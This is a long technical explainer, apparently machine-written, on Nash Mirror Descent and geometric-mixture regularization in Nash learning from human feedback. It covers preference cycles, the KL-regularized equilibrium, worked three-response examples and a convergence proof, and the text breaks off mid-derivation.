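# Nash Mirror Descent (Nash-MD) and geometric-mixture regularization in Nash learning from human feedback

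## The preference game that Nash-MD is meant to solve

Nash Mirror Descent (Nash-MD) is an algorithm for fine-tuning language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to compute the equilibrium of a two-player game. In this game, two language models answer the same prompt, and a model scores when people prefer its answer. Nash-MD trains only one model, which competes against a geometric mixture of itself and the model it started from.

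Nash-MD applies to the last stage of training a chat model, when developers already have a supervised fine-tuned model that writes fluent text and imitates good examples. They collect comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such comparisons to improve the model, and Nash-MD belongs to an alternative approach. For a given prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over responses, called a policy and written π. The formulas below omit the prompt because the same reasoning applies to each prompt separately.

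### One score per response, or one number per pair

RLHF starts by fitting a reward model, which gives each response y a single score r(y). The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y') = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y') − r(y)))

Here P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a person prefers y to y'. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of log 9, about 2.2, gives 90%. Chess ratings work similarly. RLHF then trains the policy to produce responses with high scores.

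A preference model takes both responses as input and returns P(y ≻ y') directly, without scoring each response separately. The only requirement is that P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) add up to one. Developers can train it by ordinary supervised learning on the same comparisons.

The extra freedom matters when majorities run in a circle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three annotators who score three responses:

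| Response | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, annotators 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. For an annotator picked at random, P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = P(y₂ ≻ y₃) = P(y₃ ≻ y₁) = 2/3. A reward model that agreed with these majorities would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible. Changing the Bradley-Terry formula would not help, because giving each response a single score always produces a transitive ordering.

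How often this happens is less clear. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no pair is tied, some score can reproduce all the majorities if and only if there is no such cycle. In their simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three responses produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three annotators rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But real annotators do not rank responses at random, and a cycle in a large set may be harmless. For example, Liu and colleagues construct a case in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them.

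A Bradley-Terry fit also depends on which responses the annotators saw. Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the comparisons. In the example above, if the three responses are equally common, each has an average win rate of one half, so the fit gives all three the same score. If y₂ instead makes up half the data and the other two a quarter each, the averages for y₁, y₂ and y₃ become 54%, 50% and 46%, so y₁ gets the highest score and y₃ the lowest. A policy that maximizes this score always answers y₁, although two thirds of the annotators prefer y₃ to it. An ideal preference model would not depend on this distribution, but Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a learned one still does to some degree, because its accuracy depends on where the comparisons were dense.

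Reward and win rate can favor different policies even when preferences contain no cycles. In another example from the same paper, the Bradley-Terry model describes every pair exactly, with scores of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. Suppose the policy must produce y₁ twice as often as y₂. Mixing y₁ and y₂ then gives the highest expected score, about 0.73, while always answering y₃ gives 0.69. Yet y₃ wins 50 out of 99 comparisons with that mixture. The margin is tiny, but the constraint stands in for penalties that developers use in practice.

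### The game between policies

A preference model compares responses, and training needs a comparison of policies. The win rate of π over π' is the probability that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π':

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all pairs y, y'

Similarly, P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of the single response y against π'. In the game, one player picks π and earns P(π ≻ π'), and the other picks π' and earns 1 − P(π ≻ π').

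A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Because the game treats both players alike and the payoffs always sum to one, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a policy π* that wins at least half the time against every opponent. Nash learning from human feedback aims to find this policy.

In the three-annotator example, no single response can be that policy, since each one loses to another with probability 2/3, but the uniform mixture can. Every response wins against it with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, so no opponent beats it more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that in games without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority, and is a mixture otherwise.

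Munos and colleagues regard the mixing as a benefit because it reflects a divided population. They describe three types of people whose average preference is cyclic. If the types make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three responses almost those probabilities. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry score chooses one response every time, and switches to a different one if the small imbalance reverses. This contrast is sharpest when neither method has a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual penalty, the reward-maximizing policy also spreads its probability and no longer switches abruptly.

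### Staying close to the reference policy

Nash-MD solves a version of the game that includes such a penalty. Let μ be the reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it becomes large when π puts probability on responses that μ almost never gives. The regularized payoff is

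P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π', μ)

where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own distance from μ. The opponent's penalty appears with a plus sign so that the two payoffs still sum to one, but it has no effect on a player's own best choice.

There are two practical reasons for the penalty. First, the preference model is probably most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which often came from μ or a similar policy. Far from μ, a high predicted win rate may be an error. Second, the developers may already trust μ to be safe.

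The equilibrium now has a useful form. Fix the opponent at π* and look for the best reply, which maximizes

Σ π(y) P(y ≻ π*) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y))

over all π that sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) equal to a constant λ, the multiplier for that constraint, gives

P(y ≻ π*) − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) − τ = λ

Solving for π(y) and absorbing the constants into the normalization leaves π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). At equilibrium the best reply to π* is π* itself, so

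π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)

The formula raises the reference probabilities of responses that do well against the equilibrium policy, lowers those of the others, and normalizes the result. With τ = 0.1, a ten-percentage-point advantage in win rate multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e, about 2.7. RLHF with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form, with the score r(y) in place of the win rate. Unlike r(y), the win rate depends on π*, so π* appears on both sides of the equation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) identifies this fixed point as a quantal response equilibrium, a game-theory concept for players who favour better options but don't always choose the best one.

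In the three-response cycle, the equilibrium without the penalty gives each response a probability of one third. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives y₁ 60% and the other two 20% each, solving the condition numerically gives an equilibrium of about 47% for y₁, 17% for y₂ and 35% for y₃. Compared with the reference policy, y₃ gains the most because it beats y₁, but y₁ is still the most likely response.

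Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the formula can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/τ). It also leaves any response with zero probability under μ at zero, however good the response is. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) contains the same observation for multi-turn conversations.

Does such a π* always exist, and is there only one? For a finite set of responses, existence follows from a standard minimax theorem, because the payoff is concave in a player's own policy and convex in the opponent's. For uniqueness, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains a short argument. Suppose v and w both satisfy the equilibrium condition. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

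log(w(y)/v(y)) = (P(y ≻ w) − P(y ≻ v))/τ + constant

Multiply both sides by w(y) − v(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(w, v) + KL(v, w). The constant disappears, because w and v both sum to one. What remains on the right is

(P(w ≻ w) − P(w ≻ v) − P(v ≻ w) + P(v ≻ v))/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0

Two KL divergences sum to zero and neither can be negative, so both are zero and w and v are the same policy. This argument covers only equilibria in which both players use the same policy, but Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness for the whole game. The argument here requires τ > 0 but not transitive preferences, so it holds even when preferences are cyclic.

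### Mirror descent, and policies that circle

The equilibrium condition is not a recipe, since one has to know π* to evaluate its right side. Algorithms therefore approach π* in steps. Mirror descent with a KL penalty is a common choice. Given the current policy πₜ and some measure g(y) of how good each response is at the moment, it picks the policy that maximizes

η Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π, πₜ)

The number η is the step size. The same calculation as before gives

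πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(η g(y))

Each step thus multiplies every probability by a factor that grows with g(y) and then normalizes, which is why the method is also called multiplicative weights. The KL term measures distance from the *current* policy and limits the size of one step. It is separate from the game's penalty for moving away from μ.

In plain self-play without the reference penalty, g(y) is P(y ≻ πₜ), the win rate against the current policy. Suppose the policy for the three-response cycle starts at 50%, 25% and 25%. Since y₁ is common, y₃ has the highest win rate and y₂ the lowest. One step with η = 1 moves the policy to roughly 50%, 24% and 26%. As y₃ becomes common, y₂ starts to gain, and later y₁ gains at the expense of y₂.

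The policies cycle, but their average converges because suitable step sizes make regret shrink to zero. Regret is the gap between a player's average payoff and what the best fixed policy would have earned against the same opponents. Let π̄ be the average of all policies so far. The win rate of any policy π against π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual πₜ. Since each πₜ earns one half against itself, this average can exceed one half by at most the regret. Once the regret is small, no policy can beat π̄ much more than half the time.

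Fictitious play, from 1951, also relies on averaging. At each iteration, the player computes a best response to the uniform mixture of the opponent's past policies, and that mixture converges to equilibrium in games of this kind.

None of this makes the current policy converge. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a family of no-regret methods that includes multiplicative weights, in the limit of infinitely small steps. In zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. In the cycle example, the unregularized equilibrium is the uniform policy, which wins half the time against any policy. For infinitely small steps, this keeps KL(π*, πₜ) constant, and the policy moves along a closed curve around the equilibrium. With steps of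 finite size, this divergence increases. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) cites a 2018 result by Bailey and Piliouras that multiplicative weights drifts away from an interior equilibrium, towards the boundary where some options have almost no probability.

These results concern games without a KL penalty towards a reference policy. In the regularized game, the penalty pulls every policy back towards the reference policy μ and damps the rotation, so the results don't imply that mirror descent must circle there too. They do show that a regret bound alone does not guarantee convergence of the current policy, called last-iterate convergence, which needs a separate proof. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) recounts that such proofs exist for some modified methods in zero-sum games, including the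 extragradient method.

The distinction hardly matters for a small game, because averaging a table of probabilities is trivial. With language models, however, sampling from the average of 1,000 past policies means picking one at random and using it to generate the whole response, so all 1,000 must remain available. At two bytes per parameter, a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take up 14 terabytes. Fictitious play also needs responses from the past models during training, to estimate win rates against the mixture. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the storage and inference requirements of averaging prohibitive, and Munos and colleagues give the same reason for wanting an algorithm whose last policy is the one to keep.

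## The Nash-MD update, step by step

Unlike plain self-play, Nash-MD starts each mirror-descent step from a blend of the current policy and the reference policy μ, and scores responses by their win rate against that blend. The exact algorithm is tabular, meaning it stores a separate probability for every possible response and can change each one freely. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so Munos and colleagues use the tabular version for their theory and an approximation for training.

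### One iteration

An iteration starts from the current policy πₜ, the reference policy μ, the penalty strength τ and a step size ηₜ small enough that ηₜτ is at most 1. Let βₜ = ηₜτ. The first operation forms the geometric mixture

mₜ(y) = πₜ(y)^(1−βₜ) · μ(y)^βₜ / Zₜ

where Zₜ is the sum of the numerators over all responses. At βₜ = 0 the mixture is the current policy, and at βₜ = 1 it is μ. The second operation computes the win rate of every response against the mixture:

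P(y ≻ mₜ) = Σ mₜ(y') P(y ≻ y'), summed over all y'

The third multiplies the mixture by a factor that grows with these win rates, and the fourth normalizes the result:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ mₜ(y) exp(ηₜ P(y ≻ mₜ))

Only differences between win rates matter, because normalization cancels any constant added to all of them. With ηₜ = 1, a win-rate advantage of ten percentage points raises a response's odds relative to another by about 11%.

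The same update solves a maximization problem. Among all policies π, the new policy is the one that maximizes

ηₜ P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π, mₜ)

This is the general mirror-descent problem with mₜ in place of πₜ and the win rate against mₜ as the measure of quality. The penalty τ enters only through the weight of μ in the mixture.

Taking logarithms gives a third form:

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ηₜτ) log πₜ(y) + ηₜτ log μ(y) + ηₜ P(y ≻ mₜ) + constant

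Since ηₜ = βₜ/τ, the terms can be regrouped:

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − βₜ) log πₜ(y) + βₜ [log μ(y) + P(y ≻ mₜ)/τ] + constant

Apart from normalization, the bracket is the logarithm of μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ mₜ)/τ), the best reply to mₜ under the KL penalty. Each iteration therefore moves the log-probabilities a fraction βₜ of the way from the current policy to that best reply. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) write their algorithm for the same game in this form, with two such moves per iteration, each against a different opponent.

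For their main theorem, Munos and colleagues use ηₜ = 2/(τ(t+2)), with t counting from zero. This makes βₜ = 2/(t+2) for any τ, so the weight on μ is 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 in the first four steps and falls to 2% at t = 98. The opponent is therefore μ itself at first and almost the current policy later on. With this schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy after T steps is bounded above by a quantity proportional to 1/T.

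*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses the name "Nash Mirror Descent" for a different algorithm, which draws N responses when a prompt arrives and then adjusts two linked policies over those responses. Its KL terms penalize divergence between successive policies, and it does not use a geometric mixture with μ.

### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 0.9. The reference policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the schedule becomes ηₜ = 4/(t+2).

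At the first step η₀ = 2 and β₀ = 1, so the mixture is μ and the initial policy has no influence. The win rates are

P(a ≻ μ) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58

P(b ≻ μ) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.30

P(c ≻ μ) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.62

The factors exp(2P) are 3.190, 1.822 and 3.456. Multiplying them by μ gives 1.914, 0.547 and 0.346, and dividing by the total of 2.806 gives the new policy, about (0.682, 0.195, 0.123).

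The second step has η₁ = 4/3 and β₁ = 2/3, so it takes the cube root of each current probability and multiplies it by the reference probability to the power 2/3. The products are 0.626, 0.260 and 0.107, which normalize to (0.631, 0.262, 0.108). Against this mixture, the win rates P are 0.561, 0.291 and 0.648. The factors exp(4P/3) are 2.114, 1.474 and 2.371, and the new policy is about (0.675, 0.195, 0.130).

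| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ, the first opponent | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Win rate against it | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.620 |
| Policy after step 1 | 0.682 | 0.195 | 0.123 |
| Second opponent (β = 2/3) | 0.631 | 0.262 | 0.108 |
| Win rate against it | 0.561 | 0.291 | 0.648 |
| Policy after step 2 | 0.675 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Third opponent (β = 1/2) | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.115 |
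| Win rate against it | 0.552 | 0.289 | 0.659 |
| Policy after step 3 | 0.670 | 0.196 | 0.134 |
| Regularized equilibrium π* | 0.647 | 0.207 | 0.146 |

The last row comes from solving π*(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) numerically. Against π*, the three responses win 52.4%, 30.0% and 67.6% of the time, and substituting these rates into the formula gives π* again.

The probability of response a starts at 0.6, overshoots to 0.682 and then falls towards 0.647. The first step scores a against μ, which gives c, the one response that usually beats a, a probability of only 10%. As c becomes more common, a's win rate falls from 0.58 to 0.55 over the three steps, and its probability then falls too.

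Most of the drop in KL(π*, π) comes in the first step, from 0.0275 at the reference policy to 0.0033. It then falls to 0.0019 after the second step and 0.0013 after the third.

### What the geometric mixture minimizes

For a given β, the geometric mixture is the distribution p that minimizes

(1 − β) KL(p, πₜ) + β KL(p, μ)

To check this, write out both divergences and collect the terms:

Σ p(y) [log p(y) − (1 − β) log πₜ(y) − β log μ(y)]

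The definition of the mixture gives (1 − β) log πₜ(y) + β log μ(y) = log mₜ(y) + log Zₜ, so the whole expression equals KL(p, mₜ) − log Zₜ. Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = mₜ and positive otherwise.

The result is older than Nash-MD. In *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths*, Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020) credit it to Grosse, Maddison and Salakhutdinov (2013). Both papers address a different problem, estimating normalizing constants, where geometric mixtures form a path from a distribution that is easy to sample to one that is hard to sample.

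In Nash-MD, the single penalty KL(π, mₜ) equals (1 − βₜ) KL(π, πₜ) + βₜ KL(π, μ), up to a constant. The first term limits how far the policy moves in one step, and the second pulls it towards the reference policy μ.

If the arguments of both divergences are reversed, the objective becomes (1 − β) KL(πₜ, p) + β KL(μ, p), and its minimizer is the arithmetic mixture (1 − β)πₜ + βμ. Vecer (2026), in *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility*, sets out both results for the general problem of combining several experts' probability models. The original objective heavily penalizes giving probability to a response that πₜ or μ almost never produces, while the reversed objective penalizes giving little probability to a response that either of them produces often.

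The arithmetic and geometric mixtures can differ a lot when the policies disagree. Suppose πₜ gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, while μ gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. With β = 1/2, the arithmetic mixture is (0.455, 0.09, 0.455). The geometric mixture is about (0.339, 0.322, 0.339). It gives the middle response much more weight because that is the only response with a probability above 0.01 under both policies. In the worked example, πₜ and μ are much closer, so the choice of mixture hardly matters. At the second step, an arithmetic mixture would be (0.627, 0.265, 0.108), almost the same as the geometric one.

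*DemoPSD* (2026) uses a geometric mixture of two next-token distributions as a training target, partly because of this preference for agreement. The other reason given is that arithmetic mixtures spread probability too widely when the two distributions have different peaks, while geometric mixtures stay sharper. That isn't always true, since the geometric mixture in the example above is more spread out than the arithmetic one.

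A larger β means that μ more strongly suppresses responses to which it assigns low probability. Take a response with probability 0.5 under πₜ and one in ten billion under μ. Before normalization, its weight in the geometric mixture is about 0.000007 at β = 1/2 but 0.32 at β = 0.02. Munos and colleagues' schedule decreases β over time, so μ dominates the early opponents and has little influence on the later ones. However, a response with probability exactly zero under μ stays at zero for every positive β.

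Arithmetic mixtures are much easier to sample than geometric ones. One can choose μ with probability β and πₜ otherwise, then draw the whole response from the chosen policy. Vecer proves that an arithmetic mixture of any number of sources can always be represented this way, with one random choice of source at the start.

Flipping a coin to choose which policy to sample from can't produce the geometric mixture, because the weight of each response depends on its probability under both policies. Computing the exact probabilities also requires Zₜ, a sum over all responses. This sum takes three additions in the worked example, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it has about 10^470 terms.

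*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) contains another mirror-descent method that needs a geometric mixture, and describes exact sampling from the mixture as challenging in practice. For language models, Munos and colleagues instead mix the next-token distributions, which gives a different distribution over whole responses.

### Online mirror descent has the same penalty and another opponent

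The geometric mixture also appears in online mirror descent, the standard no-regret method, when one applies it to the regularized game. There the opponent is the current policy πₜ. The measure of quality g(y) is the derivative of the regularized payoff with respect to π(y), taken at πₜ. Leaving out a constant, it is

g(y) = P(y ≻ πₜ) − τ log(πₜ(y)/μ(y))

The second term lowers the score of any response that has already gained probability relative to μ. Online mirror descent chooses the policy that maximizes ηₜ Σ π(y) g(y) − KL(π, πₜ). Collecting all the logarithms in this expression gives

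−Σ π(y) [log π(y) − (1 − ηₜτ) log πₜ(y) − ηₜτ log μ(y)]

This is the sum from the previous derivation with a minus sign, so it equals −KL(π, mₜ) plus a constant. The two algorithms therefore choose the policies that maximize

Online mirror descent: ηₜ P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π, mₜ)

Nash-MD: ηₜ P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π, mₜ)

The KL terms are identical, but Nash-MD also uses the mixture as the opponent. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* has a conversational version of each algorithm. Its version of online mirror descent writes the penalty as two KL terms, one towards μ and one towards πₜ. This form avoids the sampling problem because it only needs responses from the current policy. The paper also interprets Nash-MD as self-play, with the mixture as the player.

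In the three-response cycle, both algorithms take the same first step if they start at μ. At the second step, online mirror descent scores the responses against the policy (0.682, 0.195, 0.123) instead of the mixture. The win rates become 0.529, 0.276 and 0.695, and the new policy is about (0.662, 0.196, 0.141). Its KL divergence from the equilibrium is 0.0005, compared with 0.0019 for Nash-MD. This example shows that playing against the mixture does not always bring faster progress, though one small game cannot rank the algorithms. Munos and colleagues base their case for the mixture on convergence proofs.

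The two updates also behave differently at the equilibrium. If πₜ = π*, online mirror descent stays there, because π* is the best reply to itself. Nash-MD computes the best reply to a mixture of π* and μ, which is generally a different policy. In the example, a step with η = 1 from the equilibrium moves the policy from (0.647, 0.207, 0.146) to about (0.656, 0.203, 0.141). As the step size shrinks, so does βₜ, and the displacement disappears because the mixture approaches π*. Decreasing the step size therefore helps Nash-MD reach the exact equilibrium.

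### What the update saves over fictitious play

After 1,000 iterations, fictitious play needs all 1,000 past policies to produce its next opponent, while Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference model μ. For the seven-billion-parameter model considered earlier, this reduces storage from 14 terabytes to 28 gigabytes. Storing μ takes no extra space, since training with a KL penalty already requires it.

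Nash-MD also takes smaller steps than fictitious play. In the example, the best response to μ in fictitious play without a KL penalty is to choose c every time, because c has the highest win rate, 0.62. The first Nash-MD step raises the probability of c only from 0.100 to 0.123.

Nash-MD does not really discard its history, however. Applying the log form repeatedly, with the schedule βₜ = 2/(t+2), gives the policy after T steps as

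π_T(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ m̄_T)/τ)

where m̄_T is a weighted arithmetic average of the past opponents m₀, …, m_(T−1), and the weight of mₜ is 2(t+1)/(T(T+1)). This works because a win rate against an average of policies is the average of the win rates against them. After two steps the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. After many steps, the more recent half of the opponents has about three quarters of the total weight.

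So the current policy is always the regularized best reply to an average of its past opponents. This resembles a softened form of fictitious play that favours recent opponents, but the algorithm never has to sample from those opponents again because the log-probabilities of one policy already contain their cumulative effect. Munos and colleagues note that the method also resembles Ruppert-Polyak averaging, which averages successive estimates to speed up convergence. They argue that in Nash-MD, averaging log-probabilities shapes the dynamics and is essential to the convergence proof.

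Two drawbacks offset the memory saving. Fictitious play's opponent is an arithmetic mixture, which can be sampled exactly by choosing a stored model at random and sampling from it, but this method doesn't work for a geometric mixture. The memory saving also depends on solving each update exactly. Zhou and colleagues note that with a neural network, a few gradient steps only approximate the solution of a maximization problem like the one in each Nash-MD iteration, and that the errors accumulate across iterations.

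## The convergence proof and what it guarantees

Munos and colleagues prove that the current Nash-MD policy converges to the regularized equilibrium π* . Their Theorem 1 compares the divergence from π* before and after one iteration:

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηₜτ) KL(π*, πₜ) + 2ηₜ²

The factor 1 − ηₜτ shrinks the old divergence, and 2ηₜ² is an error from taking a step of finite size. With the schedule ηₜ = 2/(τ(t+2)), it follows that after T iterations

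KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))

Doubling the number of iterations T roughly halves the bound, and halving τ quadruples it. Neither the number of possible responses nor the initial policy appears in the bound. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as last-iterate convergence at a polynomial rate, meaning that the error falls as a power of T rather than exponentially.

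### The proof

For a single iteration, write m, η and β for mₜ, ηₜ and βₜ = ηₜτ. The proof starts from the earlier split of the divergence from the mixture, this time with its constant log Z, where Z is the mixture's normalizing sum. For any policy π,

KL(π, m) = (1 − β) KL(π, πₜ) + β KL(π, μ) + log Z

Munos and colleagues bound log Z with Jensen's inequality. A shorter route is to put π = m in the identity itself. The left side is then zero, so

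log Z = −β KL(m, μ) − (1 − β) KL(m, πₜ) ≤ −β KL(m, μ)

and therefore

KL(π, m) ≤ (1 − β) KL(π, πₜ) + β KL(π, μ) − β KL(m, μ)

The next ingredient describes the step from m to πₜ₊₁. It comes from a lemma in *Fast computation of Nash Equilibria in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), which studies mirror methods that play against an improved version of the opponent. For the Nash-MD update, the lemma gives

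KL(π, πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π, m) + η [P(m ≻ m) − P(π ≻ m)] + 2η²

Since P(m ≻ m) is 1/2, the bracket is negative if π beats the mixture more than half the time, and for small η the step then moves the policy closer to π. The lemma holds for many distances besides the KL divergence. Its error term is twice the square of the largest score, divided by a constant that measures how strongly the distance curves. For the KL divergence, this constant is 1 by Pinsker's inequality. The scores ηP(y ≻ m) never exceed η, so the error term is at most 2η².

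Now let π be the equilibrium π* and combine the two inequalities:

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − β) KL(π*, πₜ) + ητ KL(π*, μ) − ητ KL(m, μ) + η [1/2 − P(π* ≻ m)] + 2η²

Everything between the first and last terms has a factor η. Collecting these terms gives

η [1/2 − (P(π* ≻ m) − τ KL(π*, μ) + τ KL(m, μ))] = η [1/2 − P_τ(π* ≻ m)]

The expression in round brackets is the regularized payoff of π* against m. At equilibrium both players have a payoff of 1/2, and no opponent can reduce the payoff of π* below that, so P_τ(π* ≻ m) ≥ 1/2. The whole term is therefore zero or negative, and dropping it leaves the one-step inequality.

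Induction turns this inequality into the bound for T steps. At t = 0 the schedule gives η₀τ = 1, so the old divergence disappears and KL(π*, π₁) ≤ 2/τ². This is below 4/τ², the value that the theorem claims for T = 1. Now suppose that the bound holds at some t ≥ 1. Then

KL(π*, πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − 2/(t+2)) · 8/(τ²(t+1)) + 8/(τ²(t+2)²)

The last term is smaller than 8/(τ²(t+1)) divided by t+2. The right side is therefore at most

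(1 − 1/(t+2)) · 8/(τ²(t+1)) = 8/(τ²(t+2))

which is the claimed bound at t+1. With many prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt, and the theorem then bounds the average divergence over prompts.

### Why the opponent has to be the mixture

The cancellation works because the update uses m twice. It starts from m, which introduces the term −ητ KL(m, μ), and it also scores responses against m, which makes KL(m, μ) the penalty on π*'s opponent in the regularized game.

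Online mirror descent also starts from m but scores responses against πₜ. The same steps then leave

η [P_τ(m ≻ πₜ) − P_τ(π* ≻ πₜ)]

The equilibrium property still guarantees π* a payoff of at least 1/2. But m may do better against πₜ than π* does, because an equilibrium policy is not necessarily the best reply to every opponent. The term can then be positive, so it cannot be dropped from this proof.

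*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proves last-iterate convergence for online mirror descent with the same schedule. Its proof treats πₜ as both the starting point and the opponent, which restores the cancellation. However, the score of a response then includes the penalty τ log(πₜ(y)/μ(y)), and the error term depends on how large that score can get.

The proof controls it through μ_min, the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. For a single turn, its bound is

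32Q² / (τ²(T+1))

where Q is at most the larger of 1 and 4τ log(1/μ_min). Munos and colleagues describe this as a dependence on the inverse of μ_min. In the theorem, only the square of its logarithm enters, which is far milder, but for text it is still large.

Suppose that the least likely response has 100 tokens and that μ gives each of them a probability of one in a million. Then μ_min is 10^−600 and log(1/μ_min) is about 1,382. With τ = 0.008, Q can reach 44, and the bound for online mirror descent is about 980 million divided by T+1. The bound for Nash-MD is 125,000 divided by T+1. Doubling the response length, with equally unlikely tokens, would quadruple the bound for online mirror descent but would not change the one for Nash-MD.

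Nash-MD avoids the problem because the only scores in its error term are win rates, which lie between 0 and 1 for any μ. The logarithms of probabilities stay inside the KL terms, where they cancel or help to form the regularized payoff. The proof therefore doesn't require a lower limit on response probabilities, though bounds of other kinds often do. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025), for example, assumes a positive lower limit on the reference probabilities, and the number of updates it needs grows with the logarithm of the inverse of that limit.

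A later result weakens the case for the mixture. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that plain mirror descent with a small constant step contracts towards the regularized equilibrium, without any dependence on μ_min or any additive error. The earlier theorem's dependence on rare responses therefore came from its method of proof and is not inherent to playing against the current policy.

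### The step-size schedule

The mixture weight βₜ = 2/(t+2) starts at 1, so the first update discards the initial policy, which is why that policy does not appear in the bound.

After that, the schedule has to balance removing the old divergence against adding error, since larger steps do more of both. At step t, it removes a fraction 2/(t+2) of the old divergence and adds an error of 8/(τ²(t+2)²). Both quantities shrink as t grows, but the error shrinks faster.

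The 2 in the numerator matters. If βₜ were 1/(t+1), it would also start at 1 and fall to 0, and the policy would be the regularized best reply to an equally weighted average of all past opponents. Multiplying the one-step inequality by t+1 and summing gives a bound of

(2/τ²) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T

The sum grows like log T, so this bound eventually falls more slowly than the one in the theorem. Giving recent opponents more weight removes the logarithm.

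With a constant step size η, applying the inequality T times gives

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*, π₀) + 2η/τ

The initial divergence now fades exponentially, but the bound never falls below 2η/τ, so it guarantees only that the policy ends up within about that divergence of the equilibrium. In their comparison of algorithms, Zhou and colleagues list a bound of the same form for Nash-MD, with an exponentially shrinking term plus one proportional to η/τ.

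The radius is an upper limit on the error and can be much larger than the error itself. In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.5, a single step with η = 1 moves the policy away from the exact equilibrium by a divergence of only about 0.0002, whereas the radius for these values is 4.

Because β = ητ, the radius also equals 2β/τ². With τ = 0.008, a constant mixture weight of 0.125 would require η = 15.6, and the radius would be about 3,900. A radius of 1 would require η = 0.004 and a mixture weight of 0.000032, which is almost pure self-play. So at such a small τ, this inequality gives no useful guarantee for a constant mixture weight large enough to visibly change the opponent.

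### The size of the bound

When Munos and colleagues trained language models, they tried values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02 and used 0.008 for their main comparison. At that value, 8/τ² is 125,000, and the theorem gives

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 125,000 / (T+1)

To judge this number, one can ask how far the untrained reference policy is from the equilibrium. Since π* earns at least 1/2 against μ in the regularized game,

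P(π* ≻ μ) − τ KL(π*, μ) ≥ 1/2

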